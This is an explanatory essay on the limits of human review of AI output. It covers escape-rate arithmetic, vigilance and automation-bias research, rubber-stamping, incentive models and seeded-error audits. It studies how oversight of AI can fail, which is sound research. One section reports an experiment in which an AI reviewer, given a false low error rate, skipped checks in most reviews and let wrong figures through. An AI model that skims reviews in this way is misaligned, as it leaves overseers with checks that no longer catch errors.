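# Can human review keep making up for AI errors? Vigilance limits and rubber-stamping

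## What a human check of AI output is supposed to achieve

In human review of AI output, a person inspects what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it, and can reject or correct it. For example, a lawyer reads an AI-drafted brief before filing it, and a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. AI systems sometimes make errors, and the people who deploy them count on reviewers to find those errors before they do harm. Lawmakers also rely on human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. In 2026 the New York courts adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. It requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the New York rules and guidelines and concluded that they treat careful human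 review as sufficient protection.

Whether a human check of AI output is sufficient depends on its results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise starts from the claim that the main objective of oversight is to mitigate risk. By that standard, a reviewer's signature has no value in itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warns that merely including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Overseers can also take over when a system breaks down or judge whether a decision is fair, but catching errors is what lets an organisation use a system that is less reliable than its work requires.

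### How a check substitutes for reliability

Suppose an AI system produces N outputs in a month, and a share q of them (the error rate) contain an error that matters. Reviewers find some share of those errors, the catch rate, and miss the rest. Call the miss rate m. The errors that pass the check and reach use, the escaped errors, then number

escaped errors = N × q × m

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that face large numbers of AI-assisted submissions, multiplies the same quantities but uses different symbols. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a version of the formula for a single output, in which the chance of catching an error rises with the minutes spent checking.

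If an AI system makes errors at rate q and reviewers miss a fraction m of them, the error rate in the work an organisation uses is q × m. To keep that rate at or below a tolerable level r, reviewers must catch at least 1 − r/q of the errors. The more accurate the system, the smaller the share they need to catch. If the organisation tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers must catch 98% of the errors when the system is wrong 5% of the time, 90% when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 80% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

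The outlook is less good if we judge review by the number of errors that escape it instead of their share. Naito argues that the number is the right measure wherever errors do severe or irreversible harm. In Naito's example, AI speeds up development and a review agency receives three times as many applications. Better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and 5% of them are wrong. A few years later, the error rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and the firm uses the system ten times as much.

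| | Outputs a month | Error rate | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Later, catch rate holds | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Later, catch rate falls | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 30% | 150 | 350 |

If the reviewers still catch the same share of errors, the firm produces ten times as much work with the same 100 escaped errors. If their catch rate has dropped to 30%, 350 errors escape. The average output is still safer than at the start, because 0.35% of outputs carry an escaped error instead of 1%, but three and a half times as many errors reach people.

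The success of human review therefore depends on whether the catch rate holds as volume grows and errors become rarer. The formula treats N, q and m as separate quantities, but they may not vary independently. The error rate falls from one in 20 outputs to one in 200, while the reading time, at five minutes an output, grows from about 830 hours a month to about 8,300.

The 80% starting figure is not pessimistic. Sandia National Laboratories (2014), the US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed research on industrial inspection going back to the 1950s and found that error rates of 20% to 30% are common. Planners can also easily treat such a figure as a constant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which software flags suspect payments in the US food-aid programme and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among them. It also tests rates of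 60% and 100%. Raising the rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 17 to 21 when reviewers saw only flagged cases. A constant rate is plausible there because four in five flags point to a real error, so reviewers find errors often. Someone reading raw AI output with a 0.5% error rate would rarely come across one.

The miss rate is also an average over different kinds of errors. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, which a reviewer can look up, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. The draft gives no sign of what is missing, so a reviewer has to redo the work to find it. If a fifth of a system's errors are omissions, reviewers who look only at the output cannot catch more than 80% of its errors. And if developers remove the blatant errors first, the catch rate will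 fall even though the reviewers have not changed.

A manager cannot work out the catch rate from the review log alone because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors that its reviewers catch. In the example, the number of caught errors falls from 400 to 150 when review weakens, and a manager could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the AI. Distinguishing weaker review from better AI requires an independent audit of outputs that have already passed review, or seeded errors, which are known errors placed among the real items to measure the reviewers or keep them attentive.

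### No check, a short check, and a miss

An error can escape because nobody checked the output, because the reviewer cut the check short, or because the reviewer looked at the error and missed it. An approval mark or a catch rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened. For example, reviewers would catch 30% of errors if they opened three in every eight outputs and caught their usual 80% of the errors in those, or if they opened every output but noticed only three errors in ten. More staff would help if outputs were going unopened, but might do nothing if reviewers were missing errors in the outputs they opened.

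Naito's account of overload covers the first two failures. When outputs need more reviewer time than is available, some go unreviewed or each gets a less careful reading. In Lijo's thought experiment about the short check, two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One reads it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both have nominally reviewed it. People may cut a check short out of laziness or pressure, but they may also have good reason to, since checking takes time and catching a rare error may not justify it.

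Psychologists have named several ways people fall short as checkers, but these do not correspond exactly to the three failures.

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. The person is looking at the screen when the signal appears but doesn't report it. The *low-prevalence effect* is the rise in the share of targets that people miss when targets become rare. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. This effect comes from rarity rather than time on the job, although a reviewer may well experience both at once. Most of these misses also happen while the person is looking, but a searcher may instead stop early because there is usually nothing to find. Experimenters have to do some work to tell these two kinds of miss apart.

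*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. It leads to short checks or, at the extreme, none. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. It can cut a check short, as when a doctor accepts the software's diagnosis without opening the patient's notes, or make a check fail, as when the doctor reads notes that contradict the diagnosis and accepts it anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, observes that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and offers a single model based on attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do in most offices.

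*Rubber-stamping* is formal approval without an inspection that could have led to rejection. Naito describes how reviewers at an overloaded institution start to approve submissions in batches, or go by the applicant's reputation, while reporting the same throughput as before.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides more exact terms for what happens when someone does review AI output. A reviewer sees a series of outputs, most of them without errors, and either objects to each one or lets it through. Objecting to a real error is a *hit*, and letting one through is a *miss*. Objecting to a sound output is a *false alarm*. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer objects to.

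A reviewer's results depend on two things, sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and it depends on knowledge, attention and how visible the errors are. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before objecting. If two reviewers have the same sensitivity, the one who requires less evidence catches more errors but also sends back more good work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. Williams, working from a legal perspective, arrives at much the same two measures, which are how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

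The example firm shows why the criterion matters. If its reviewers catch 80% of errors and raise a false alarm on 1% of sound outputs, they start with 400 hits and 95 false alarms a month, so about four in five objections are right. Later, the same reviewers, performing just as well, produce 400 hits and 995 false alarms, so most objections are wrong. Colleagues complain, and reviewers start to ask for more evidence before they object. In the textbook version of the theory, where the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, reviewers who tighten their criterion until they catch only 30% of errors cut their false alarms from 995 to about 11. This might feel to them like getting better at the job, but their sensitivity has not changed, and 350 errors a month now escape.

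The distinction also affects which remedies work. New instructions or a different penalty for misses can shift a reviewer's criterion, but poor sensitivity is harder to fix because the reviewer can no longer tell correct output from faulty output, or never could.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that people will not keep up as checkers predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

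Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, beginning with Mackworth's, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

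A deeper problem would remain even if the operator paid more attention. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable in a general way.

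Taking over is also difficult because operators lack practice. Manual skill decays without use, and knowledge of how a plant behaves comes from running it and seeing the results. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be effectively a beginner, yet must step in when the plant is misbehaving and requires above-average skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

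She considered remedies, among them a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even at some cost in efficiency. She advised against one that sounds attractive, making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, on the ground that operators would stop trusting it. (A seeded error is a gentler thing, since the reviewer can learn afterwards that it was a plant.)

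Bainbridge's argument may also apply to people who review AI output. In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged the problems still unresolved after more than three decades. He recalled an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling the system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that extended use weakens the abilities an overseer needs, though theirs is a position paper that draws on studies of several quite different kinds of AI use.

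The half-hour limit does not apply directly to reviewing AI output, because it concerns a person watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Someone reviewing a contract has something to read, can stop, and can look things up. Checking can also be far easier than producing, as when a reviewer only has to confirm that a citation exists, and in such cases the "impossible task" is possible. The point about practice applies better, because it depends on who does the work, not on its pace. Bainbridge also noted that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", and that they are less effective under it. A reviewer whose queue has grown tenfold has lost that advantage unless the number of reviewers has grown to match.

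## Theory: how much checking pays as AI errors become rarer

Reviewers whose catch rate falls as the AI improves may be doing what their employer should want. Checking takes time on every output but helps only when there is an error, so each minute of checking achieves less as errors become rarer. In Lijo's model of how much checking is worthwhile, a sensible reviewer does not check at all when the error rate is below a certain threshold.

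### The point at which checking stops paying

In the model, an AI system produces a draft that contains an error with probability q, the error rate, and a worker checks it for V minutes. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the worker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The formula comes from search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes to deal with later. Lijo's example sets R at 10 minutes and c at 600, or ten hours.

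Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. Let x be the chance that the draft still contains an error the worker has not found. The next minute finds it with a chance of about x/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The worker should therefore stop when x(c − R)/κ has fallen to one, which happens when x reaches

κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

If the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, and the worker should use the draft unchecked. Above that threshold, the worker should check until the chance of a remaining error is down to 0.85%, which takes longer when the error rate is higher.

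| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

A well-calibrated worker, one who knows the AI's true error rate, lets through 8.5 errors per thousand outputs whether the AI is wrong one time in five or one time in a hundred. Until the error rate drops below the threshold, a more accurate AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. As the AI's error rate falls across that range, the share of errors caught drops from 96% to 15% without any lapse by the worker, so a low catch rate alone doesn't show that review has failed.

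Easier checking does let fewer errors through. If links to sources cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, the threshold and the share of outputs with a missed error both fall to 0.17%. Higher stakes also lower the threshold. When a missed error wastes ten hours, an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time needs no checking. When a missed error wastes a hundred hours, each output is worth checking for about nine minutes, as long as for the 5% system in the table. The case for checking less therefore disappears if people give better AI more consequential work.

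This conclusion also depends on counting everyone's losses. If the firm follows the model as it goes from 10,000 outputs a month with a 5% error rate to 100,000 with a 0.5% error rate, it stops checking and the number of escaped errors rises from 85 a month to 500. The average loss per output, counting both checking time and damage from escaped errors, falls from about 14 minutes to 3. The firm is better off if the ten hours assumed for each escaped error cover all the harm, but the people affected still face nearly six times as many errors.

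### What the result assumes

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repaired drafts are sound, that there are no false alarms, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. The constant escape rate depends on some of the model's assumptions. When Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes, the rate drifted as the AI improved. If the worker stops at the first error instead of using all the planned time, the share of outputs with an escaped error rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

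The exponential formula also implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which is wrong for omissions that leave no trace in the draft. If a fifth of errors are such omissions, they all escape in addition to the constant 0.85%, so a more accurate AI does then mean fewer escaped errors.

A change in κ would have the opposite effect. If developers remove the obvious errors first and the remaining ones take ten minutes to find instead of five, the escape rate doubles to 1.7%, even though the reviewer is still behaving sensibly. The model doesn't account for reviewers who find errors harder to notice because they are rare, or who start to demand more evidence before objecting.

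### Believing the AI is better than it is

Now suppose the worker over-trusts the AI and believes its error rate to be f times lower than it is. The worker stops when the chance of a remaining error seems to be 0.85%, but the true chance is f times higher. Checking time falls by κ ln f minutes, f times as many errors escape, and the total cost per output rises by

κ(f − 1 − ln f) minutes

A worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output. The worker saves about 12 minutes on checking and repairs, but 8.5% of outputs now carry an escaped error instead of 0.85%, which adds about 46 minutes of damage. A manager who looks only at timesheets would see the time saved but not the damage, and would approve. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses much less, about 7 minutes per output.

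These figures hold only if the over-trusting worker still does some checking, which in the example requires a true error rate above 8.5%. At a true rate of 2%, a worker who believes it is 0.2% skips the check and loses only 2.5 minutes on average. At 0.5%, the same tenfold underestimate loses no time, because skipping the check is right anyway. For a given loss per error, tenfold over-trust does the most damage while the AI is still fairly unreliable.

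The exact loss depends on the exponential formula, but Lijo proves that a worker who believes errors are rarer never checks more or lets fewer errors through, whatever the shape of the detection curve.

### Showing that checking can stop

A worker needs to know the error rate to judge whether it is safe to stop checking. Lijo points out that this rate, q, doesn't come with the model, so someone has to estimate it by auditing drafts. If the true rate were at the 0.85% threshold, the chance that k audited drafts were all free of errors would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which is below 5% when k is 352. An organisation that audits 352 drafts of one kind and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold.

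Even an AI that is good enough to go unchecked can easily fail this test. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would still fail three times in ten. If the auditors miss a fifth of the errors, they need about 440 clean drafts instead of 352. If an error wastes a hundred hours instead of ten, the number rises from 352 to about 3,600. Few people who stop checking because the AI "has been fine lately" will have nearly this much evidence. A new model version or a different kind of task would also need fresh evidence.

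### An AI reviewer given true and false error rates

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worth the time whenever more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

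When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but almost always looked up either every line or none. At 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half of reviews covered every line, and at 10% and above all of them did. The model had predicted a gradual increase in checking.

Lijo's test of over-trust used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. Reduced checking explains the whole difference, since the reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the stated record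 as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment shows that a false track record alone can make review faster and worse, without boredom or fatigue. It shows nothing directly about people. It used one model that was given explicit costs, and a reviewer that accepted the 3% figure and skipped the check was following its instructions correctly. The experiment also can't show how often reviewers miss errors when errors are rare, because none of the drafts in the 2% condition contained one.

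### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

In the model, the worker counts all ten hours lost to an escaped error as their own loss. In most organisations, someone else bears much of it. If the worker feels only a tenth of the loss, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile to them rises from 0.85% to 10%. A worker who has accurate beliefs and isn't particularly lazy will then pass on, unchecked, everything from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

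Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this gap between worker and institution. In their model, a worker can do the task by hand, use the AI's result unchecked, or check it first. A small difference in checking ability can change which option is best for the worker, so two workers who check almost equally well may behave quite differently. In the main example, the institution has nearly twice as much at stake as the worker. Some poor checkers then give the task to the AI and produce worse results than they did by hand, even though this is the best choice for them. A more capable AI can increase the number of such workers, because more poor checkers stop working by hand.

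*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, examines how much a firm would have to pay supervisors to stay vigilant. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay required rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm may then delay adopting the AI, run it unsupervised and accept the failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even when a supervised AI would give the best results.

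Suppose, for example, that a check takes ten minutes and finds 80% of errors. The firm cannot see whether the reviewer did the check, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. With an error rate of 5%, checking raises the chance of a correct output from 95% to 99%. For that gain of four percentage points to be worth the reviewer's time, the bonus must be at least 250 minutes' pay. With an error rate of 0.5%, the gain is only 0.4 points, so the bonus must be at least 2,500 minutes' pay. The firm pays almost all of this money for outputs that the AI would have got right anyway.

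Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate q approaches zero. This covers random spot checks of ordinary outputs, which a reviewer who never checks would pass 99.5% of the time in the example. How fast pay must grow is less certain. If it rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, it must grow at least tenfold when the error rate falls tenfold. For more elaborate pay rules, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so a fall from 5% to 0.5% raises it by about 77% for a worker who is indifferent to risk. Such a rule might therefore remain affordable at realistic error rates.

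The proof also assumes that pay cannot be negative and that the firm rewards nothing except final correctness. Relaxing either assumption changes the outcome a good deal. For the ten-minute check, and a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the figures in minutes' pay are:

| How the firm pays | Single payment or penalty, 5% error rate | Single payment or penalty, 0.5% error rate | Average pay per output, 5% | Average pay per output, 0.5% |
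|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every correct output | 250 | 2,500 | about 250 | about 2,500 |
| Base pay, with a penalty for every escaped error | 250 | 2,500 | 10 | 10 |
| Bounty for every real error caught | 250 | 2,500 | 10 | 10 |
| Bounty for every seeded error caught, with errors seeded in 5% of outputs | 250 | 250 | 10 | 10 |

Penalties and bounties keep the average pay down to the cost of the check because they reward checking only when it makes a difference. Some professionals already face something like the penalty, since a court can fine a lawyer and an employer can dismiss a careless reviewer. But in the example, even a diligent reviewer misses one error in five and, when the error rate is 0.5%, would lose more than a week's pay for each miss. Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk, and the firm can penalise only the errors it learns about. A bounty for real errors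 avoids the fines, but at that error rate it pays out only once in 250 outputs.

### Auditing the supervisor

Yin and colleagues' proposed remedy is seeded errors, which avoid long waits for a payout. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer cannot tell in advance which tasks these are, so has to check them all to earn the bonus. The incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how much it pays for each catch, not on the AI's own error rate. In theory, a firm that can audit its reviewers this way escapes the contracting paradox.

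The seeded errors have to be convincing, because a reviewer who learns to spot them could collect every bonus and still miss the real errors. An employer can create them by altering correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look unlike real ones. It can also reuse real mistakes that earlier reviewers corrected, but this requires a stock of them. Yin and colleagues argue that reviewers should be unable to recognise a well-made seeded error without checking the output. They also assume identical reviewers who know how often the employer plants errors and respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts. Their experiments simulated such reviewers, so they did not test whether people would respond the same way.

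The employer could instead pay for checking it can observe, such as opening the source documents. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding observable checks makes more workers verify, and fewer workers end up with worse results. But workers may go through the observable steps without really checking, like the operators Bainbridge described, who wrote down readings without noticing them.

An audit also has to be worth paying for. If 0.5% of outputs contain errors and each escaped error wastes ten hours, a ten-minute check saves the firm only 2.4 minutes on average, so the firm should not buy the check even if it pays only for the ten minutes. If each escaped error wastes a hundred hours, the check saves 24 minutes. The paradox matters in cases like this, because the check saves more than twice the time it takes, but a firm that can only reward correct outputs would have to pay the equivalent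 of 2,500 minutes to get it done.

### More outputs than reviewers can check

Even well-paid, attentive reviewers have limited time. Naito argues that review remains genuine only if the total time needed to review the outputs fits within the time reviewers have. If that workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload will eventually exceed capacity. When the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years if there is no further hiring, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by 11.4 years.

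Harm can rise even before reviewers run out of time, as at the review agency whose applications tripled while the error rate only halved. Overload adds to the harm by lowering the catch rate. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

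Some evidence suggests that output is growing rapidly. According to figures Naito collects, researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But a one-month jump is weak evidence of steady growth, and Naito acknowledges that nobody has measured the capacity limit.

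The argument is weaker if a better AI needs less checking per output. Under Lijo's model, reviewing 10,000 outputs with a 5% error rate takes about 1,480 hours a month, while reviewing 100,000 outputs with a 1% error rate takes about 1,380. The same staff could therefore handle ten times the volume, although about 850 errors would get through instead of 85. If the harm from an error is valued at a thousand hours instead of ten, the same change in volume and error rate raises the review time from about 5,300 hours a month to 39,900. So staff capacity is a much tighter limit when errors are very harmful.

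Naito limits the argument to such fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like, no mechanical test can establish correctness, and people or organisations are held responsible for errors. This covers patent offices but not a company running its own AI, which can limit its output to what it can review. *The Supervision Paradox*, an earlier paper (Naito, 2026), drew the stronger conclusion that autonomous use of AI in high-loss fields will shrink as AI becomes more capable. That doesn't follow if institutions accept weaker review or find a way to check outputs without reading each one.

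AI reviewers are one possible way. People can check an AI reviewer's work by auditing a random sample of what it passes, which answers Naito's objection that somebody must verify the reviewer too, without repeating all its work. The 352 clean audits are enough to show an error rate below 0.85% whether there are 10,000 outputs or 100,000. But to keep the number of escaped errors at 85 a month while volume grows tenfold, the institution would have to show an error rate below 0.085%, which takes about 3,500 clean audits. Sampling also leaves most outputs unread, so it can't be relied on to stop a particular error that does irreversible harm.

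## Laboratory experiments on attention over time

In Lijo's model, a worker takes as long on average to find an error at the end of a shift as at the start. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s whether people can sustain attention that steadily. In most of their experiments, a person watches or listens for infrequent signals, and the detection rate often falls within the first half hour.

### Mackworth's clock test

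During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On long flights, an observer watched a radar screen for the small blip a submarine made. The observers were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long a radar watch should last.

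Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one a second. A dozen times in 20 minutes, it jumped two steps at once. Each participant sat alone in a closed cabin, shielded from outside noise, and reported the double jumps. Some did this for two hours. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more gradually until the end. Noyes notes in a short history of the field that people also took longer to respond.

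A fall of that size would matter to the example firm, but its reviewers would still catch most errors. If their catch rate dropped from 80% to 70% for every output, they would miss 150 errors a month instead of 100. The drop to 30% in the earlier table would need some other cause.

The National Academies' chapter reports that in many later studies the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can start within a few minutes. People therefore lose part of their ability to detect signals early on and continue at a lower level, rather than suddenly losing attention at the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that this smooth curve describes groups and that individuals rarely follow it closely.

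### Which tasks produce a decrement

Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, reports that the decline is greatest when signals are brief, faint, improbable or simple. The *event rate*, which is the number of items (signals or not) that the observer sees or hears each minute, also has a large effect. When it is high, people detect fewer signals and their performance falls more steeply, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing makes detection worse still, because the observer can't rest between items.

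According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), the British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse over time at detecting signals that remain present.

Memory load also affects how performance changes over time. In a *simultaneous* task, observers have everything they need for the judgment in front of them. In a *successive* task, they have to compare each item with a standard they remember. Parasuraman tested both kinds with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits fell over time in every group, but sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate.

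A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that losses of sensitivity were more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the average effect sizes, in which a larger number means a larger fall in sensitivity between the start and end of the session:

| Comparison | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
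| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

Someone who reviews AI output mostly works with symbols (words, numbers or code) at a fairly slow pace. Only four conditions in the table combine symbols with a slow pace, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about this kind of work.

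Making monitoring tasks more complex has had contradictory effects. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but people still missed many signals throughout.

### Why detection falls

The best-known explanation for the decline in attention over time is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that vigilance is hard mental work, and Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated these tedious tasks as a substantial mental burden. Sleep loss and harder tasks can steepen the decline, as this theory predicts. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which tasks that used both spatial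 and verbal memory produced larger declines than tasks that used only one. But it is unclear what the resource is, and *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model".

Other researchers blame monotony. People report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on, and they often do better when the task is more varied or engaging. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a version of this explanation in 2015, in which mental capacity stays constant but people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task.

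A third group argues that people shift effort to whatever seems more rewarding. This resembles the calculation in Lijo's model, except that people make it unconsciously. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the fall in performance. But motivating people from outside isn't easy. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards helped only briefly.

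People may also detect fewer signals because they adopt a stricter criterion. In signal detection theory, an observer should report a signal when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, where

β = (share of non-signals ÷ share of signals) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Suppose an observer expects one item in ten to be a signal but learns during the watch that the true figure is one in a hundred. The expected ratio of non-signals to signals rises from 9 to 99, so the observer should require 11 times as much evidence before reporting a signal. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies supported this account. Observers at first overestimated how common signals were, then reported fewer as they learned the true rate.

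That adjustment would be sensible, but it can go too far. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis that people judge how common signals are by how often they report them. As they become stricter, they report fewer signals, conclude that signals are rarer than they are, and become stricter still. The same could happen to a person reviewing AI output who never learns about missed errors.

### Telling the explanations apart

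A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, while lower sensitivity should reduce hits without a matching fall in false alarms. But people in many vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the number can barely fall, and a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek demonstrated the problem in 2016 by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. For one group, the stream included names of creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers compared responses to these lures with responses to the targets, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift in criterion remained. Fraulini et al. (2017) disputed their theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the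 literature, and think it is unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses across all vigilance tasks.

A newer method varies the strength of the signal and models how often people report it at each strength. One version of the model is

chance of a report = (1 − L) × Φ((s − b)/σ) + L × g

Here L is the lapse rate, the share of items on which the person isn't paying attention, and g is the chance of guessing "signal" during a lapse. When the person is attentive, the function Φ gives the probability of reporting a signal, based on how far the signal strength s exceeds the cutoff b relative to the noise σ in the person's judgment. A higher b means a stricter criterion, and a higher σ means lower sensitivity.

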